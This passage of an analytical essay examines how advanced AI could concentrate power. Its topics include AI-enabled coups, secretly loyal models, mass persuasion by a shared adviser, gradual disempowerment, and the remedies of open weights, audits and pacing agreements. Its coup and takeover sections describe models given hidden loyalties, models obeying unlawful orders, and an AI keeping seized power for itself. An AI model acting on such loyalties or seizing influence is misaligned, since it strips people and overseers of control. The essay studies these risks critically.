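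Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its voluntary steps either. Outsiders never saw the delayed model's original schedule, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The post accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

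### Superintelligence in one field at a time

Another way to keep the gap manageable is to let AI far exceed people only in particular fields. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes systems that concentrate on specific problems and have limited autonomy. Suleyman argues that people would have to keep a general, self-improving system contained and aligned forever, and says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer for how to do this.

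His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of very difficult published cases, while he says human doctors solve about 20 per cent at most and order more expensive tests. The reply about governing experts applies quite well to such a system, because hospitals eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right. A system that knew only medicine would also be poorly equipped to win an election.

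Specialised systems would be worse at problems that cross fields, such as an epidemic, which involves biology, transport and public opinion. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely than these systems, and says that overcoming this would take coordination among companies and governments.

It is also doubtful that the fields would stay separate. Suleyman's first example of humanist superintelligence is an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which covers most of life. A year later, he published the perplexity of MAI-2 Base, a broadly trained model of the kind developers use to make general systems, and in the same announcement he spoke of delivering safe AGI within a few years. Researchers could test the approach by giving a medical system hacking or persuasion tasks. If it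 did well, it would be specialised only in how people used it. The approach would also fail if general systems diagnosed disease so much better that hospitals stopped buying the specialised ones.

### Raising human abilities

The gap would also shrink if people became more capable. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to help people keep up with AI. An implant might let someone exchange information with a computer much faster, but reading speed isn't what stops most people from following a research proof.

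A more advanced implant might do some of the wearer's thinking. If its conclusions appeared in his mind and he couldn't check them, his understanding wouldn't have grown. He would be like the man with the infallible adviser, except that he might mistake the advice for his own thoughts. A manufacturer that could alter the implant remotely would have more power over him than Torvald had over Nora.

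People could also learn by working alongside AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a proposal for "co-improving AI", in which people and AI systems would jointly choose research goals, design experiments and evaluate the results, with the aim of making both more intelligent. According to the proposal, this would be more transparent and easier to steer than AI that improves itself, and would produce important new ideas faster. The claim about speed is hard to believe for a superintelligence, which would spend most of its time waiting for people. Choosing this route would probably mean giving up some speed for understanding.

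Human abilities would also have to grow very quickly. If AI and people started with equal abilities, and AI's doubled every year while people's grew by 10 per cent, AI's would be about twenty times as great after five years. Nobody can measure ability in such units, but under any similar assumption, raising human abilities limits the gap only if something else slows AI down.

Researchers could test whether people are keeping up with AI by planting serious faults in an AI's plans and measuring what share of the faults people find, using whatever training or implants they have. If people found 80 per cent of the faults in plans from one generation of AI and 50 per cent in plans from the next, they would be falling behind, even if they had become much cleverer. This test would also measure the gap OpenAI wants to limit more directly than perplexity does.

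## Who controls the assistants

People might be able to find every fault in an AI's plans and still have no say in its purpose. An assistant that empowers its users also gives influence to whoever sets its objective, to users who can afford more of it, and perhaps to the assistant itself. Everyone could become more capable while most people have less control over their shared future.

Suppose a company with 50 staff sells each of a town's 1,000 residents an assistant that does the work of ten people. Each resident can now do eleven times as much as before. But if the company runs another 100,000 copies for itself, the residents' share of the work that they and the company can do falls from 95 per cent to about 1 per cent. This may be harmless if the company only wants to invent medicines. If it wants to buy up the town's land or choose the mayor, the residents will find the company much harder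 to stop than before.

Heitzig and Potham propose an AI that distributes power fairly among the residents. Even if it did, the residents would still depend on it, or on whoever could retrain it.

### Taking power without followers

Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, officials who will go on collecting taxes and engineers who will keep the electricity on. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days.

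In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing work that a small group would otherwise have to recruit people to do. A head of state could fill the army and the ministries with AI systems that obeyed only him. A developer could make a system secretly loyal to someone other than its official users, so that it served them well until that person needed it. Or a few people inside one company could have sole use of AI whose abilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, nobody outside could match.

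AI could make a plot much easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people who have to know about it. Suppose a plot needs 10,000 people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, that chance rises to about 99 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to take part in coups. But 10,000 copies of one model may all refuse an illegal order or all obey it, whereas 10,000 soldiers will usually include some who refuse. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove the refusal. In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiments, subordinate models mostly obeyed unlawful commands. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want auditors to look for secret loyalties and several independent institutions to have access to the most powerful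 systems.

No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI that can do nearly all the work of soldiers and officials, including the physical work. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A system with its own aims might then keep the power for itself.

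### When nobody needs people's work

A government that never breaks the law may still neglect people it doesn't need. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. States that depend on natural resources for income tend to do less for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine think governments and companies that depend on AI for income would have similar incentives, because spending on schools, wages and welfare would no longer bring them a return.

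Suppose a government spends €100,000 educating a child who will later pay €300,000 in taxes. If AI takes over the work and the adult pays only €20,000, the treasury loses €80,000 on each child. Voters may insist on schools anyway, but the government no longer gains financially by providing them. Workers also lose bargaining power. A strike that closes a port earning €1 million a day gives the owner a strong reason to negotiate. If AI runs 95 per cent of the port, the strike costs only €50,000 a day, so the owner has less reason to negotiate.

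Drago and Laine write in a later part of The Intelligence Curse that power might then depend entirely on land, capital, natural resources and control over AI. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that he reworked for the series, Laine counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money. He worries that society as a whole would lose its ability to change, and says he is not complaining that some people have more money than others. If people no longer rise through their work, whoever is at the top when AI arrives may stay there.

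Unequal access to AI would add to this. A tenant and a landlord might each have a superintelligent lawyer in court, but the landlord could pay for a thousand times as much computing. The tenant may then lose more often than she would have before such lawyers existed, even though hers makes a better case than any human lawyer could have. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' paper similarly lost influence to assistants that nobody had designed to harm them.

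The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for schools, hospitals and many government jobs. Their citizens mainly lack the power to vote out their ruler. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So people whose work matters less may stay fairly prosperous but lose political power, though strong institutions may protect them if those institutions already exist.

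Most rich countries also support pensioners, whose work nobody needs, although pensioners vote and have working children. Drago himself told the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies aren't guaranteed to stop caring about ordinary people, and his claim is about how strong their incentive to care would be.

### One adviser for a billion people

An AI system could gain influence over a society without owning anything or giving orders, if enough people asked its advice. Suppose a billion people consult the same adviser on a yes-or-no question, and it moves 2 per cent of them from no to yes. That changes 20 million choices. If all the voters in a two-candidate election consulted such an adviser, moving 2 per cent of them from one candidate to the other would change the margin by 4 percentage points.

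If people consulted many independent advisers, the tilts would partly cancel. Suppose 1,000 advisers have a million users each, and each tilts 2 per cent of its users in a random direction. Each adviser moves 20,000 choices, and the typical net shift is 20,000 × √1,000, or about 630,000. The number of advisers matters, and so does their independence:

| Advisers sharing a billion users | Net shift in choices |
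|---|---|
| One | 20 million |
| Ten, tilting independently | typically about 6 million |
| 1,000, tilting independently | typically about 0.6 million |
| 1,000, of which 600 tilt one way and 400 the other | 4 million |

The last row may be the most realistic for a world with many brands of assistant, because developers train on much the same data and often copy one another's methods. Many brands might also run on the same few models.

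A developer might want the tilt, but it could also be an accident of training, or serve an aim that the system had acquired without anyone noticing. It would be hard to find in any of these cases. To detect a shift from 50 to 52 per cent reliably, researchers would have to compare about 10,000 people who had used the adviser with about 10,000 who hadn't. They couldn't make that comparison if everybody used the adviser.

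Television networks and newspapers have had a similar reach, but they address the public openly, so their rivals can hear what they say and attack it. An adviser talks to each person in private and can give each a different reason.

No one knows how large such a tilt would be in practice. The persuasion experiments show that AI can move opinions when someone instructs it to. Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude don't show whether it moves its users in the same direction.

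### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if nobody staged a coup and every AI system did what its owner asked. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well, the paper says, partly because people vote, boycott companies and choose what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in one role after another until the systems no longer depend on them, which then weakens people's influence as voters and consumers.

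In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and wages for about 60 per cent of income. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Suppose that, after AI has taken over most work, the economy is ten times as large but people's share of spending has fallen from 70 to 10 per cent. People would then spend 43 per cent more than before but have much less influence over what companies make. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and point out that it would look like prosperity. It could become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and the prices of necessities such as heating rose faster than people's incomes.

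People might also stop learning a skill well before AI could replace it. A student who expects AI to do all translation in five years has little reason to train as a translator, and the resulting shortage of translators gives companies another reason to use AI.

Culture has similarly depended on people to hold beliefs and customs and pass them on. Those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with it. AI can produce and spread ideas itself, so that limit may no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because models reproduce it so easily.

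States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need led many rulers to provide schools and share power. If AI generates the tax revenue, guards the borders and runs the offices, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens, and it can also use AI to predict and prevent protests. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

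Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these institutions to correct one another only moves the problem from one institution to another. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, for example, citizens would depend on the government for money, whereas the government used to depend on them. Companies that had grown rich by replacing people could also spend some of their wealth on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

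Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the kind of feedback that makes things worse. People in them lose their jobs, culture and influence with little resistance. Jedlička thinks this is bad sociology because people act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes it fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause strikes, new political parties or violence well before AI could do everyone's work. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

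This is a good objection to the idea that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less reassuring than it first seems, because resistance could fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose to competitors who don't. A violent conflict might also frighten a government into relying on AI soldiers sooner. Jedlička argues that other futures are possible, but doesn't claim that conflict would turn out well.

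The decline might also not be steady. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of how firms combine people and AI, suggests that where firms use both, people's share of the work may shrink continuously as AI improves. But where some firms use only people and others only AI, a small improvement in AI can put all the human-only firms out of business. Suppose bakeries that use only people sell a loaf for €2.00 and bakeries that use only AI sell one for €2.05. If the AI bakeries' costs fall by 3 per cent and they cut their price to match, their loaf sells for €1.99, and every human-only bakery may close unless customers will pay extra for bread baked by people.

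This would make disempowerment harder to foresee. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track figures such as the share of major business decisions made mostly by AI and the amount AI spends without supervision. Those figures might stay reassuringly low and then jump within a single year.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people's skills and finds a sudden change there too. In the model, human ability holds up until AI's capability passes about 0.85 on a scale, then collapses. Recovery from near zero takes longer than institutions plan for. Requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability, and occasional breakdowns help because they force people to practise. The remedy is plausible, but the scale exists only in the model, so nobody can tell how close real systems are to 0.85. The paper also applies the same equations, with different settings,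 to pocket calculators and to slavery in ancient Rome, so the model may be flexible enough to fit almost anything.

There is even less evidence from real use. Sharma and colleagues suggest that before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, and the people in them often let the AI's values replace their own, much important work could drift away from what people want. They have no data on whether such teams win.

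### Competition, loyal assistants and open weights

Competition is the usual remedy proposed for powerful companies. OpenAI says it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and wants many AI developers to succeed. If an assistant flatters its users or favours its maker's products, they can switch to another. Having several strong developers would also make a coup harder, because a plotter using one company's AI might face a government using another's.

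But competition also pushes companies to replace people. Suppose ten haulage firms each make a profit of 3 per cent of sales and spend another 5 per cent on having people check their AI's decisions. One firm drops the checks and cuts its prices by 4 per cent. Its profit rises to about 4 per cent, while a rival that matches the new price and keeps its checks loses money. Within a few years none of the ten firms keeps people in charge, even if all their managers would prefer to. More competition among hauliers would only speed this up. A law requiring every firm to keep the checks would stop it, but somebody would have to write and enforce that law.

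Assistants loyal to their individual users might spread influence more widely. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposes giving everyone a superintelligent assistant that knows them deeply and helps them reach their own goals. He contrasts this with directing superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output".

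This answers part of the objection about makers, because the users choose the goals. But Zuckerberg intends to deliver the assistant to billions of people through Meta's products, including glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Meta would still decide how the assistant was trained and what it recommended by default, so it could become the single adviser in the example above. Users would depend on Meta's good will, which is what Pettit objects to. The law could help by giving assistants' makers a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's, with penalties for serving anyone else at the user's expense.

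An assistant's loyalty also doesn't help people whose work nobody needs. It can help someone write an excellent job application, but it can't give an employer a reason to hire them. *The Intelligence Curse* therefore recommends deliberately developing technology that keeps people relevant, such as AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. That may work for some years. After computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a time, but people now add very little.

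A more radical way to reduce a company's control over a model is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, change it and keep using it even if the company objects. Open weights protect users from the company better than a promise of loyalty does, because nobody can secretly alter a copy that users hold themselves.

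Open weights protect everyone else less well, since a company can't take back a model that turns out to be good at designing viruses. If a hundred laboratories, each with a small yearly chance of an accident, are a serious danger, a million owners of a superintelligence would be a worse one. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that Meta will have to be careful about what it open-sources, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reads this as a sign that the company may be preparing to scale back. Open weights also leave users unequal. A tenant and a landlord could download the same AI lawyer, but the landlord would have more computers to run it on.

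### Shared ownership, auditors and public control

If income from AI replaces wages, people could receive a share of that income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the tokens that AI systems process, and argues that governments must pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, because voters have the most leverage while the state still needs them. But the tax would make the government depend on income from AI instead of its citizens' work, which is the condition the paper warns about.

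People would be safer owning shares in the AI companies than relying on government payments, though shared ownership would do more to relieve poverty than to prevent loss of control. If every citizen had voting shares, the government could stop their income only by taking their property, and citizens could vote against replacing the remaining human staff. But if they were allowed to sell, many would do so when they needed money, and the shares would end up with the rich. A ban on selling would prevent this only while the law stayed in force. Shareholders in large companies also rarely control what managers do, and they would find it harder still if AI did the managing.

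Outside auditors would help uncover what AI companies hide. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, the first step in Amodei's September plan is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, would have ongoing access to a company's systems and training, much as employees do. Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

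Such access would be a real improvement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the perplexity scores OpenAI has published. Evaluators inside the company could verify them. If they watched the training, they might also notice an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty, which they could easily miss by testing only the finished model. But the company can withdraw its invitation, and evaluators can only report what is wrong, so somebody else must have the power to act on their reports.

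Public control would provide that power. A government could license the most capable systems, own them or run them itself. The best argument for public control is that citizens can vote out a government but not a company's board. The Harvard Salient objects that Ball's version of it would create a government-run monopoly at everyone else's expense. The objection has some force, because a government that owned the only superintelligence would control the AI as well as the army and the police, which is close to what someone would need to stage a coup.

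Government licensing of AI systems would concentrate power less than government ownership. If companies owned the systems, one agency licensed them and courts could overrule the agency, anyone plotting to seize control of them would need all three on their side. Each would check the others to some extent, as long as they didn't all take advice from the same model.

### Rivals and gatekeepers

The two main remedies, competition and agreed limits, interfere with each other. Competition limits what any one developer can do to the public, but it also drives out human oversight and puts any developer that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Agreed limits would relieve that pressure, but someone would have to decide who may exceed them, and could use that power to keep rivals out. OpenAI wants both competition and shared limits.

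On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow AI down, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of the alleged coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other companies responded. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

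Public agreement with an essay isn't obviously a contract, and these are only allegations. But Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. In *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Loupia (2026) reports similar fears among American competition law specialists.

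The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the most powerful companies control how safe it is. According to Financial Express, the plaintiffs suggest that the companies ask Congress, the White House or government agencies for safety rules or an exemption from competition law. Amodei's essay also said it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between the companies. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI didn't need an exemption or a new law before starting.

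The plaintiffs' advice is good in principle, since a rule that a legislature makes in public is easier to contest than a private agreement. But it doesn't help if the government declines to act, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. An American law also wouldn't bind anyone in China. The state newspaper China Daily described the proposed agreement as a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China has its own interest in criticizing the agreement, but Amodei's essay did mention widening America's lead.

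Airlines compete on fares and routes even though a public regulator, which owns no planes, decides which planes may fly. Something similar might work for AI if the rules limited only what was dangerous. But seemingly technical details of the rules could still decide which companies survive. If safety tests cost €500 million a year, a developer with sales of €50 billion would spend 1 per cent of its sales on them, while a newcomer with sales of €200 million would have to close. A capability limit set just above the leading developer's current model would protect its lead equally well. A fairer rule would charge companies in proportion to their sales and apply the strictest tests only to the most capable models.

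The regulator would also need people who understood the systems, and most of those people work for the companies it would regulate. It could ask a superintelligence for help, but that would give one of the systems it was meant to control influence over the rules. At a minimum, it would need advice from systems made by different developers, and staff who could still find faults planted in that advice.

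Citizens could hold such a regulator to account through courts and elections, but Kulveit and colleagues expect both to weaken as the state stops needing people. A legislature that wants the public to be able to control the regulator therefore has a reason to create it early, while the government still depends on its taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
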